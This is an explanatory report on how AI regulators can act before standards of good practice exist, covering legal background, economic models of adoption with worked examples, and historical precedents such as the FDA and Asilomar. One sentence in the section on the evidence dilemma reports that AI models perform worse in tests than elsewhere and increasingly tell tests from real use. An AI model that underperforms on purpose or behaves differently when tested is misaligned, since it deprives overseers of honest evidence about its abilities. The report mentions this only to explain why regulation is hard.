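# How oversight bodies should act before standards of good AI practice exist

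## What it means to oversee AI without an agreed standard

Public oversight bodies supervise how firms build and use artificial intelligence (AI). They can be regulators, licensing agencies or government safety institutes with legal powers. In older fields, oversight bodies can usually compare a firm's conduct with a standard of good practice, an agreed, checkable description of what a competent and careful firm does. AI has no such settled standard. The lack matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Even without a standard, legislatures and regulators have to decide which systems firms may release, what testing to expect and when to step in.

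### How an open word in a law gets its content

Safety laws rarely spell out what a firm must do. They tend to use open terms such as "reasonable", "appropriate" or "state of the art", which other people define later. British workplace law, for example, requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces that law, explains the phrase as a balance between the risk and the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In court, the employer must prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

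The phrase "reasonably practicable" does not supply the quantities needed to calculate what it requires, and judges do not always supply them either. In R v Chargot (2009), the Law Lords, then the UK's highest court, described the general aims of the law but, as the trade magazine SHP regretted, gave no guidance on what the phrase means. In daily practice, its meaning comes from technical standards, trade custom and earlier decisions. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) is guidance for the regulator's own inspectors on using good practice to judge a particular employer.

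An inspector who finds a circular saw without a guard can point to a technical standard that describes the guard, competent workshops that fit one, and past cases. She does not have to estimate the chance that somebody loses a finger. The employer could have found out about the standard, the usual practice and the cases in advance.

European Union (EU) law formally links the open word to the standard. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that, under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission requests standards and the European standards organisations, led by CEN and CENELEC, draft them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each finished standard against the legal text and, if the two match, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a system that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity",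 meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

### What is missing for AI

The European process has run late at the drafting stage. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, pointed to the size and diversity of the drafting committee, which has to reach consensus. More basically, he said, the regulator had asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, but the Commission would still have to check them. Smith wrote in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that the delays had put the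 law's timetable in question, and the EU has since postponed some of the duties concerned.

Industry custom offers regulators little guidance yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. They differ in the risks they cover, in how they define a dangerous level of capability and in what the company does when a model reaches it. Practices are starting to converge, for instance through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But there is little evidence on how well any of them work, partly because few developers report incidents, so a regulator who made them the standard would be adopting practices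 that haven't been shown to reduce harm.

Past cases are scarce too, for reasons that will not disappear quickly. Bengio and colleagues note that victims can already sue under ordinary law, but that harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice. They add that responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the firm that builds an application on it, the firm that deploys the application and the user. In the UK, it is also unclear whose decisions would count. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a patchwork of laws and many regulators, with no single body to co-ordinate them.

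The most detailed recent inventory of what one country lacks is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published in November. The UK has a well-regarded AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, which tests frontier models. The institute is not a regulator, however, and works through voluntary cooperation. That does not guarantee it access to a model before release or news of an incident, or that anyone will act when its assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. The committee lists ten gaps:

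1. no definition of acceptable harms or of risk thresholds;
2. no statutory power to get access to models;
3. no independent verification of safety claims;
4. too little control over training, containment and internal use before release;
5. no evidence of safety before release;
6. no mandatory incident reporting;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can undo;
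9. inadequate liability and redress;
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The first gap affects some of the others more than the rest. A power to halt deployment is hard to use without some idea of how much risk justifies a halt, and evidence of safety before release has to show that a model meets some criterion. Access to models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers do not depend on a threshold in the same way. A government could introduce them first, and they would produce some of the information it needs to set one.

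But more information alone would not close the first gap. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of the UK Parliament, records continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. Research can narrow that disagreement, but how much risk a society should accept is a different kind of question. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that a government answerable to Parliament should decide it, and other countries may well decide differently. A standard of good practice for AI therefore needs both findings about what works and a political choice about how much risk to accept, and at present there is little of either.

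### The evidence dilemma and the Collingridge dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the regulator's problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about new risks and how to reduce them arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may introduce and entrench measures that turn out to be ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The first edition in the series, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the risk of acting early more mildly, saying that measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary".

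Part of the dilemma is scientific, because tests before release do not reliably predict what a model does afterwards. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the more reliable models, so a regulator relying on those scores would have missed the problem. Models can also perform worse in tests than elsewhere, and they increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

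Another difficulty is that developers keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the model's results in internal tests. Outsiders can hardly repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Competition also discourages testing, because a company that delays a release to test more may lose customers to one that does not.

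AI also changes faster than the law. Some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which serves as a proxy for how capable, and so how risky, a model is. Developers have since found that they can make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power when it answers. The training threshold can miss this gain entirely, even if it was a sensible proxy when legislators chose it.

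The problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could still change it easily but lacks information, because nobody can foresee the technology's effects well enough to know what to change. Later the effects are plain, but society lacks the power to change the technology quickly or cheaply because so much depends on it.

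The two dilemmas overlap. Collingridge worried that a technology would become entrenched because nobody acted in time, while Bengio and colleagues also worry that a rule will become entrenched because it was made too soon. An oversight body can make both mistakes at once if its early rule protects the early technology, for example by writing the leading firms' current methods into law.

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, call the contrast between acting wrongly and waiting dangerously a fallacy, because it assumes that regulators get only one attempt, when rules can change as people learn. They accept that early regulators often look in the wrong place. When steam trains were new, they write, the authorities feared that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded.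 But they do not consider waiting neutral, since a decision not to act also shapes what happens next. Their argument is weakened by a problem they raise themselves, which is that rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests a change, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions favour stability. Whether regulators get a second attempt is a factual question, and the answer may depend on how they made the first.

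Waiting makes sense only if evidence accumulates in the meantime, and it may bring little when the evidence sits inside companies that have reasons not to share it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policy should help produce the evidence on which later policy will rest. They quote an account of early research on the ozone hole, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look. Rishi Bommasani, interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), says that calls for more evidence have served to block regulation in the past. Such calls may still be sincere, but a body that decides to wait should be able to name the evidence it is waiting for and who will find it.

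### The courses open to an oversight body

Collingridge's answer was to proceed by trial and error, keeping decisions reversible, limiting the harm from mistakes, and helping people learn quickly. The options open to an oversight body today differ mainly in how closely they follow this approach.

- Deliberate deferral is a stated decision to postpone a rule, as opposed to simply not acting. The body may name a date or an event that ends the delay.
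- A provisional principle is a general duty, such as a duty to manage serious risks, that firms must or should follow now and that the body means to make specific later.
- A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which selected firms test a product for a limited time, often under relaxed rules.
- Mandated evidence collection is a duty on firms to test, disclose or report incidents, whether or not the law restricts what they do otherwise. California's SB 53 is an example for frontier developers.
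- Conditional permission is approval or payment that a body grants early, and that lapses or can be withdrawn if the required evidence does not follow.
- Case-by-case enforcement means acting on a single harm under general powers that the body already has, such as consumer protection law, without first writing a rule for AI.

A body may also eventually write the missing standard itself or endorse one that others have written. Many schemes combine several of these courses. For example, a sandbox may come with a duty to report, and a deferral with a general principle that applies in the meantime.

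### Measuring learning and entrenchment

Overseers of medicine, finance and the internet have sometimes had to act before good practice was clear. Two measures allow us to compare these cases.

The first measure is for regulatory learning, a change in what an oversight body knows that can change its rules or decisions. It is the time from the first use of a product or practice to a finding that changed a decision. The second measure is for entrenchment, which occurs when an early practice continues despite evidence against it because it has become hard to change. It is how long the practice continued after that evidence appeared, and it applies to a regulator's own rules as much as to the habits of firms.

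In a hypothetical case, hospitals start using a diagnostic tool in year 0. In year 3, a study finds that the tool misses disease in older patients. The regulator restricts it in year 5 because of that study, and the last hospitals stop using it on older patients in year 9. Learning took three years and entrenchment lasted six. If an equally good study had appeared in year 2 and the regulator had ignored it, learning would still count as three years, but entrenchment would count as seven.

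Both figures can mislead. A short learning time may mean only that the harm was easy to see, since people learn faster from a collapsed bridge than from a small rise in cancer. The date on which the evidence "turned" is often open to dispute, and people tend to place it too early in hindsight. A practice may also last because people honestly disagree about the evidence, rather than because it is too hard to change.

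Neither figure includes the damage done in the interval, which may matter more for some AI systems. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release. Even if a regulator learned within weeks that one was dangerous and changed its decision the same day, the copies already downloaded would remain in use.

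## Choosing whether to wait, allow a trial or demand evidence first

Economists have modelled how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Two of these models, both written with AI in mind, lead to opposite advice because they differ on how people discover the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people discover it as time passes, however few use the technology, so adoption should be gradual. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover it only through use, so faster adoption can be right, especially if society can reverse it.

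Both models replace the oversight body with a "social planner", a single decision-maker who controls adoption directly and aims to maximize total benefit minus harm. Real regulators have less power and worse information, but the models help separate considerations that public debate tends to treat as one.

### If time alone reveals harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster but may be harmful. If it is harmful, a "disaster" arrives at an unknown date and damages every sector still using the new technology. Some sectors can return to the old technology, but others are stuck. Their example of a stuck sector is secondary education, where schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that pupils learn less.

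The model needs these symbols:

- µ is the planner's current probability that the technology is harmful;
- r is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is harmful (Acemoglu and Lensman write λ, which has another use below);
- η is the probability that a sector cannot switch back;
- Qₙ and Qₒ are a sector's output with the new and the old technology, which grow at yearly rates gₙ and gₒ;
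- D is the damage per unit of new-technology output after a disaster, which differs between sectors;
- ρ is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future.

As long as no disaster happens, the planner becomes more optimistic. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

dµ/dt = −rµ(1 − µ).

This equation does not include the amount of use. Acemoglu and Lensman start µ at 20% and set r at 5%, so that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. With these numbers, µ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and to about 3% after 40.

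If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch to it once

Qₙ − Qₒ > µrη [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (D − 1)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. The bracket on the right is a stuck sector's permanent loss, which is the old output it can no longer return to plus the damage in excess of its new output. The planner multiplies this loss by the chance that a disaster arrives now and the sector cannot escape it.

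In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, damage runs from one to five times output, and half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, which grows by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new technology should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The delay is longer for the better technology because damage in this model grows with the technology's abilities. Raising the new technology's growth rate, gₙ, from 2.6% to 3.8% cuts the gap between it and the discount rate, ρ − gₙ, from 0.014 to 0.002, which makes the damage term seven times as large. By the same formula, however, the safest sectors should switch sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years instead of about 18.

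Firms left to themselves would adopt the technology sooner, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms. Taxing every sector at the same rate would slow adoption everywhere without correcting the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

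### If only use reveals harm

Gans simplifies the economy to two periods. His symbols are:

- x₁ and x₂ are the scale of use in each period, from 0 (none) to 1 (full);
- b is the benefit per unit of use;
- d is the damage per unit of use if the technology is harmful, and is larger than b;
- µ is again the probability that it is harmful, now before the first period;
- δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit in the second period.

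If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out during the first period with probability x₁. Full use always reveals the harm, half-scale use reveals it half of the time, and no use reveals nothing. If no harm has appeared by the second period, the planner's revised probability is

µ̃ = µ(1 − x₁) / [µ(1 − x₁) + (1 − µ)].

Gans calls this learning by doing. To represent Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls lab learning, he replaces x₁ with λ, a fixed chance that testing reveals the harm in the first period whether or not anyone uses the product:

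µ̃ = µ(1 − λ) / [µ(1 − λ) + (1 − µ)].

Under lab learning, early use adds no information, so learning is no reason to hurry. Under learning by doing, the chance to learn is always a reason to hurry if use is reversible. If use is irreversible, the right pace depends on what the planner expects at the start. A planner who expects the technology to be worthwhile should start more cautiously than if no learning were possible, while one who expects it to be harmful on balance may still allow some use in the hope of learning that it is better than expected.

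Which assumption fits AI better depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory evidence works for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in the test and in the world. He doubts that it works where people change their behaviour in response to the product. Generative AI may demotivate students at first by making assessment harder, but later give them better personal teaching. A laboratory study would tend to pick up only the first effect. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, an Economic Policy article on his work, concludes that only serious worry about the harm can justify a pause that would teach nothing.

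However, what can be learned in the laboratory, rather than only through use, can change. An experiment revealed the errors of the warm-sounding language models described above. A body that pays for better tests raises λ, and Gans thinks this is worthwhile because testing may be the cheapest way to learn.

### A worked example

Suppose, in Gans's notation, that each unit of use brings a benefit of b = 1 and a harmful technology does damage of d = 5 per unit. The probability that the technology is harmful is µ = 0.2, and the discount factor is δ = 0.9.

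Without further information, a unit of use is worth 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0 on average, so the planner has no reason to prefer using the technology to not using it. Any positive value below therefore comes from learning something and acting on it. Economists call this the value of information.

A half-scale release reveals harm with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If there is no warning, which has probability 0.9, the chance that the technology is harmful drops to 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. A unit of use in the second period is then worth about 1 − 0.111 × 5 = 0.444, so the planner expands to full scale. If there is a warning, a planner who can revoke permission stops and gets 0, while one who cannot is left with half-scale use of a harmful technology, worth 0.5 × (1 − 5) = −2.

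Tests that catch half of harmful cases give the same 11% without any early use. Full permission reveals whether the technology is harmful, so a planner who can revoke it keeps the benefit of 1 in the second period if the technology is harmless, which it is in 80% of cases.

| Course | First period | Second period, before discounting | Total after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and collect no evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
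| Full permission, irrevocable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-scale release, irrevocable | 0 | 0.9 × 0.444 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Half-scale trial, revocable | 0 | 0.9 × 0.444 = 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Wait while tests catch half of harmful cases | 0 | 0.9 × 0.444 = 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Full permission, revocable | 0 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

Full permission is the best option in the table if the planner can revoke it. Otherwise, it is no better than doing nothing. The power to revoke also doubles the value of the half-scale release. The trial and the tests are equally good here only because the expected benefits and harms of early use happen to be equal. If the technology were a little more likely to be harmful, the trial would do more expected harm than good in the first period, and the tests would be the better choice.

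If the damage rises from 5 to 20 and everything else stays the same, a unit of use is worth 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3 in the first period. Revocable full permission still brings 0.72 later, so its total is −3 + 0.72 = −2.28. The half-scale trial loses 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 in the first period and earns nothing afterwards, for a total of −1.5, because the planner stops whatever the trial shows. Even without a warning, the remaining 11% chance of harm makes further use worth 1 − 0.111 × 20, or about −1.2 per unit.

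Waiting for a good test does better. A test that catches 90% of harmful cases raises no alarm with probability 0.82, and when it raises none, the chance of harm is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. Use in the second period is then worth 1 − 0.0244 × 20, or about 0.51 per unit, so the whole plan is worth 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.51, or about 0.38. A test that catches fewer than about 79% of harmful cases is worth nothing here, because the risk would still be too high to go ahead after a clean result.

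So an oversight body should permit use freely in one case and hold back in the other, even if it thinks harm is equally likely in both. The choice depends on whether it can reverse the use, how severe the harm would be and where the harm would appear. The body should find these things out rather than rely on a general preference for caution or innovation.

### How likely may harm be?

Gans's set-up also gives the highest probability of harm at which revocable full permission is still worthwhile. Its value is the first-period result plus the discounted benefit in the cases where the technology proves harmless:

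b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b.

Permission beats never using the technology if this is above zero. Collecting the terms with µ on one side gives (1 + δ)b > µ(d + δb), and therefore

µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

With the first set of numbers, the threshold is 1.9/5.9, or about 0.32. Without any learning, the planner would accept a risk of at most b/d = 0.20, so being able to learn and revoke justifies a considerably larger risk. With damage of 20, the threshold falls to 1.9/20.9, or about 0.09, well below the assumed 20%.

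The 2024 draft of Gans's paper has d − δb in the denominator, which would put the first threshold at 0.46. The minus sign does not follow from his objective. At a 40% chance of harm, for example, the printed formula would allow full permission, even though full permission is worth 1 − 2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.46. The draft's formula for the best scale of an irrevocable release has a similar error, giving 0.57 in the first example when the objective peaks at exactly one half.

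### What the models leave out

The probabilities in these calculations are invented. Acemoglu and Lensman started with a survey in which the median AI expert put the existential risk at about 10%, then doubled it to cover lesser misuses. They warn that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about their parameters. In the first example, revocable full permission is worth 1.31 if the chance of harm is 10% and −0.46 if it is 40%, and few regulators could confidently say which probability is closer to the truth. A body can still work out how likely harm would have to be to change its decision, then ask whether anyone can rule that out.

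The signals in both models are also unrealistically reliable. A warning always means that the technology is harmful, so nobody withdraws a good product by mistake. Gans also assumes that full use reveals every harm within one period. If it revealed only half of the harmful cases in that time, revocable full permission in the first example would be worth 0.36 instead of 0.72. A slow harm, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI, could easily stay hidden for longer.

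Gans's assumption about small trials is probably too pessimistic. He assumes that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of full use, so a trial on 5% of the market finds 5% of harmful cases. A closely monitored trial may find many more. If it caught 90%, even with damage of 20 it would lose 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 at first and gain about 0.38 later, a net gain of about 0.23. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for a general audience, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments of this kind over a pause, although in his formal model with reversible use a partial trial is never the best choice.

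In practice people learn both from use and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the two together, with some side effects appearing only after enough use and enough time. The best policy in the model is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The cap works even if the firm knows more than the regulator. The model assumes that the firm gains more than society from success, or suffers less from failure, so it wants to expand more than society does. If the firm still stays below the cap, it has probably learned something that would make society want to slow down too. But the regulator must be able to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it.

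Assuming a single planner also leaves out rivals. Gans notes that policymakers act for their own countries, while the lessons from using AI spread abroad. Each country therefore has a reason to let others take the risk, and the world learns too little. Firms can also withhold what they know. For a regulator who cannot see what developers expect, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose two-stage approval with a test between the stages.

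Waiting may be less safe than either model implies, because both treat lost benefits as its only downside. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) separates the danger of building a stronger AI model from the danger of using the current one, which continues throughout a pause. Extra time then helps only if safety research improves protection in that time, and the regulator has to set the rules before knowing how productive that research is.

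In Gan's scenario, developers must halve the danger almost six times to stay under a monthly risk ceiling. Even if they spent all their computing power on safety research, this would take at least 17 months, and they have at most 30 months before a rival might overtake them. If the research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan could meet both limits. His inputs are a forecasting group's judgements, not measurements, so the dependence on productivity matters more than the specific month figures.

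### When permission is hard to take back

The largest values in the worked example depend on a power to revoke, which an oversight body may have on paper but not in practice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, repeats an older warning that making decisions in stages does not by itself create a real option, which is the right to act later, once one knows more. The right must be credible, the possible loss must be limited, and a genuine decision must remain.

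Commitments can build up while everyone waits for evidence, as Collingridge warned. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of nuclear reactors. After the Second World War, the two main designs used heavy or light water as the coolant. The heavy-water design initially had lower running costs and was probably safer, but it fell behind after the US Navy chose light water for its submarines and private companies built on that investment. Petrol cars also kept their lead over electric ones for decades after researchers knew that they polluted more. Governments did get rid of leaded petrol and of the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, partly because regulation encouraged research into substitutes. A power to withdraw a product is more credible if its users have an alternative.

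Politics can also weaken the power to withdraw a product, even if the law has not changed. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers and a new interest group, the industry itself, which gains political standing as its market grows.

Withdrawing permission may also fail to end the harm, for example when people have already downloaded an open-weight model or carried out an attack. In Gans's reversible case, only the use is reversible, and first-period damage counts as a finite loss that later benefits can outweigh. That calculation does not make sense for a harm that might leave no second period, and Gans directs his argument mainly at harms with precedents, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks.

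Rules have an option value as well. *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation* (Spitzer and Talley, 2014) examines rules that a financial regulator adopts provisionally and can later drop. US courts had been sceptical of counting what a regulator learns from such an experiment as a benefit, but Spitzer and Talley find no principled reason to exclude it. Their model also gives a reason for some scepticism, because regulators are plausibly too eager to experiment, although judges are plausibly too resistant.

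### Questions to answer before choosing

An oversight body will rarely be able to fill in b, d and µ with any precision. It can still put these questions to its staff, to outside experts and to the firms concerned, separately for each serious harm:

1. Which test or which kind of use would reveal this harm, and how long would that take? If only wide use would reveal it, a delay will teach little.
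2. Who will do the work during a delay? They need money, access to the product and a date by which to report.
3. Which result would change the decision? If the body would refuse after a clean trial, or permit after a bad one, it should not run the trial.
4. Can the body stop the use within days, in law and in practice, and what would customers use instead?
5. What damage would remain after the use had stopped?
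6. How bad could the harm be at the proposed scale, and would a smaller scale limit it without hiding it?
7. How likely would the harm have to be for another course to be better, and can anyone rule that figure out?
8. What harm is already happening, or would continue, while the body waits?

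## Postponing a rule on purpose

An oversight body that postpones a rule must also decide what to do about the activity in the meantime. It can let the activity continue, which lawyers call forbearance, or stop it until the rule is ready, which is a moratorium.

Forbearance puts most of the risk on the people exposed to the product, such as a patient who gets a wrong test result or a job applicant whom a faulty program rejects. They have usually not agreed to this risk and may not know about it. Under a moratorium, firms and researchers lose time and money, and future users lose any benefit the product would have brought. The users' losses are harder to see, because nobody can say which patients a delayed medicine would have helped. If a moratorium binds only some developers, it also gives the others an advantage.

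The precedents differ a good deal in how much evidence arrived during the wait and in whether the overseer could still act on it.

### Computer services and the telephone companies

By the mid-1960s, American firms were selling computing over telephone lines. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated the lines, had to decide whether to regulate the computing too. It opened the first of its Computer Inquiries in 1966 and decided in 1971 to leave data processing alone, because many firms already competed to provide it. Terminals soon began to process data themselves, which blurred the boundary between computing and communication, so the FCC opened a second inquiry in 1976. Its 1980 decision separated "basic" service, the plain transmission of information, from "enhanced" services, which also store or process it. The FCC continued to regulate basic service, but anyone could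 offer an enhanced service without asking permission, which later benefited internet access providers.

In July 1997 the Clinton administration adopted the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a general policy that the private sector should lead online trade and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on it. Congress followed in 1998 with a three-year ban on new taxes on internet access. Online trade grew very fast, and advocates of waiting have cited the case ever since. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) contrasts it with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the US government tried to regulate home taping in advance. Personal computers made that law mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

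Although the FCC left computer services alone, it put duties on the telephone carriers, which could otherwise have favoured their own services or shut out their rivals'. From 1971, the larger carriers could sell data processing only through a separate company. From 1980, carriers that owned lines had to sell transmission to competitors on the same terms as to their own enhanced services. In 1983 the FCC also exempted enhanced services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to local carriers, which is part of the reason Americans could later stay online for hours at the price of a local call. Partly because of the duties on carriers, a new internet firm in 1995 did not need the telephone company's permission to operate. In his 2003 history of the inquiries, Robert Cannon gives these duties much of the credit for the internet's success.

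It is hard to establish how much the duties mattered. Cable companies never had to share their lines in this way, and they built much of the early broadband network. In 2005 the FCC released telephone companies from the duties for broadband. It later imposed, repealed and reimposed rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, and a court struck down the latest version in 2025. The precedent supports waiting to regulate a market where many firms compete and customers can leave, but it gives much less support to waiting to regulate a bottleneck that all of those firms depend on, which in AI could be computing power or access to the leading models.

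### Laboratory tests and e-cigarettes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has twice held off enforcing its rules on a large scale. In 1976 Congress gave it power over medical devices, including diagnostic tests. The FDA considered tests a laboratory designs, makes and uses itself to be covered, but chose not to enforce most requirements against them. Lawyers call an announced choice like this enforcement discretion. The policy was reasonable at first, since most such tests were simple and hospitals used them on their own patients. By the 2010s, companies were selling complex genetic tests to patients across the country under the same policy.

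The FDA proposed closer oversight in 2014, and in 2015 it published 20 case studies of tests that had harmed patients or might have done so. The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional body for laboratory specialists, disputed many of them. The argument was hard to settle because the FDA's policy of not enforcing its rules for these tests also covered the duty to report faulty ones. The agency therefore had no systematic record of how often the tests failed, and it lacked much of the evidence it needed to end the policy.

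The FDA finally issued a rule in May 2024 that would have phased out most of its forbearance over four years. It estimated that the rule covered about 80,000 existing tests at some 1,200 laboratories. To limit disruption, the FDA planned not to require full review of most tests already on sale. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that a laboratory's testing is a professional service and not a device, and the FDA formally withdrew the rule that September. If the evidence turned in 2015, learning took 39 years and forbearance has continued for more than a decade since, though people who reject the case studies would say the evidence never turned.

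The second case, which moved much faster, began in 2016, when the FDA extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes. Products already on sale could stay on the market, but their makers had to apply for approval by August 2018. The FDA would then allow one more year for review. In the summer of 2017, the agency moved the application deadline to August 2022. It wanted to give smokers access to less harmful products and to have time to write rules on what an application should contain.

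According to the government's National Youth Tobacco Survey, 11.7% of US high school students had used an e-cigarette in the past month in 2017. The figure rose to 20.8% in 2018 and 27.5% in 2019. Paediatricians and health charities sued the FDA, and in May 2019 a federal court in Maryland ruled that the agency had in effect suspended a requirement Congress had written into law. The court then set a ten-month deadline for applications, later extended to September 2020 because of the pandemic. Use among high school students fell to 19.6% in 2020 and 7.8% in 2024.

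The postponement probably caused less of the rise than this sequence suggests. Researchers carried out the 2018 survey in the spring, before the original deadline, so the products would have been on sale anyway. Juul, the brand that drove much of the increase, had been available since 2015. But under the original timetable, products without an application would have had to leave the market in August 2018, which might have reduced the further rise in 2019. Manufacturers may also have taken the delay to mean that they had years before anyone would examine their marketing or flavours.

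However, the FDA found out about the problem within about a year, because it had a yearly survey that did not depend on the manufacturers. It did not announce that it would act against most flavoured cartridges until January 2020, about 14 months after the 2018 figures came out.

The courts ruled in 2019 that the FDA could not lawfully wait in one case, and in 2025 that it lacked the authority to end its deferral in the other. A body that plans to defer a rule should check at the start whether the law allows it to wait and whether it will have the authority to act later. If either answer is no, it still has time to ask the legislature for a clearer law.

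### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared they might make a common gut bacterium carry a cancer virus or resist antibiotics. In a letter published in July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and those that used DNA from animal viruses. No law required scientists to comply, but as far as anyone knows, they did.

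The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with a scale of precautions that matched each type of experiment to a type of laboratory. They also recommended using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines that bound the institutions it funded. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits.

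The NIH then loosened the guidelines as evidence came in. In 1977 a meeting of specialists concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the standard laboratory strain into a germ that could cause an epidemic. In a high-containment laboratory, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice did not catch the virus in the way researchers had feared. The first major relaxation took effect in January 1979, and further rounds followed until, by the early 1980s, most experiments needed no special approval. The overcautious rules lasted about a year and a half after the 1977 meeting, much less than most rules do. It helped that the rules were guidelines, which the NIH's director could revise with a standing committee. Congress had considered several bills in 1977, and if one had passed, each change might have needed a new law.

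The pause itself produced little of this evidence, because the useful experiments were done afterward, under containment. But it gave a small group time to agree on precautions before the work spread, and it was planned to end with the Asilomar meeting. It also did little harm, and the first human insulin made with the technique still reached patients in 1982.

AI developers work in very different conditions from the scientists of 1974. Most of those scientists worked at public institutions and depended on a few funders, and they had no customers yet. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that agreement had been easier because so few of them had commercial interests. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. None of the leading developers stopped.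 Winter and Bullock think an international treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and they doubt it would reduce the danger, since authoritarian states would probably continue. A narrower moratorium on one kind of experiment or one use would be closer to what the biologists did and easier to check.

### Why the EU moved its high-risk duties

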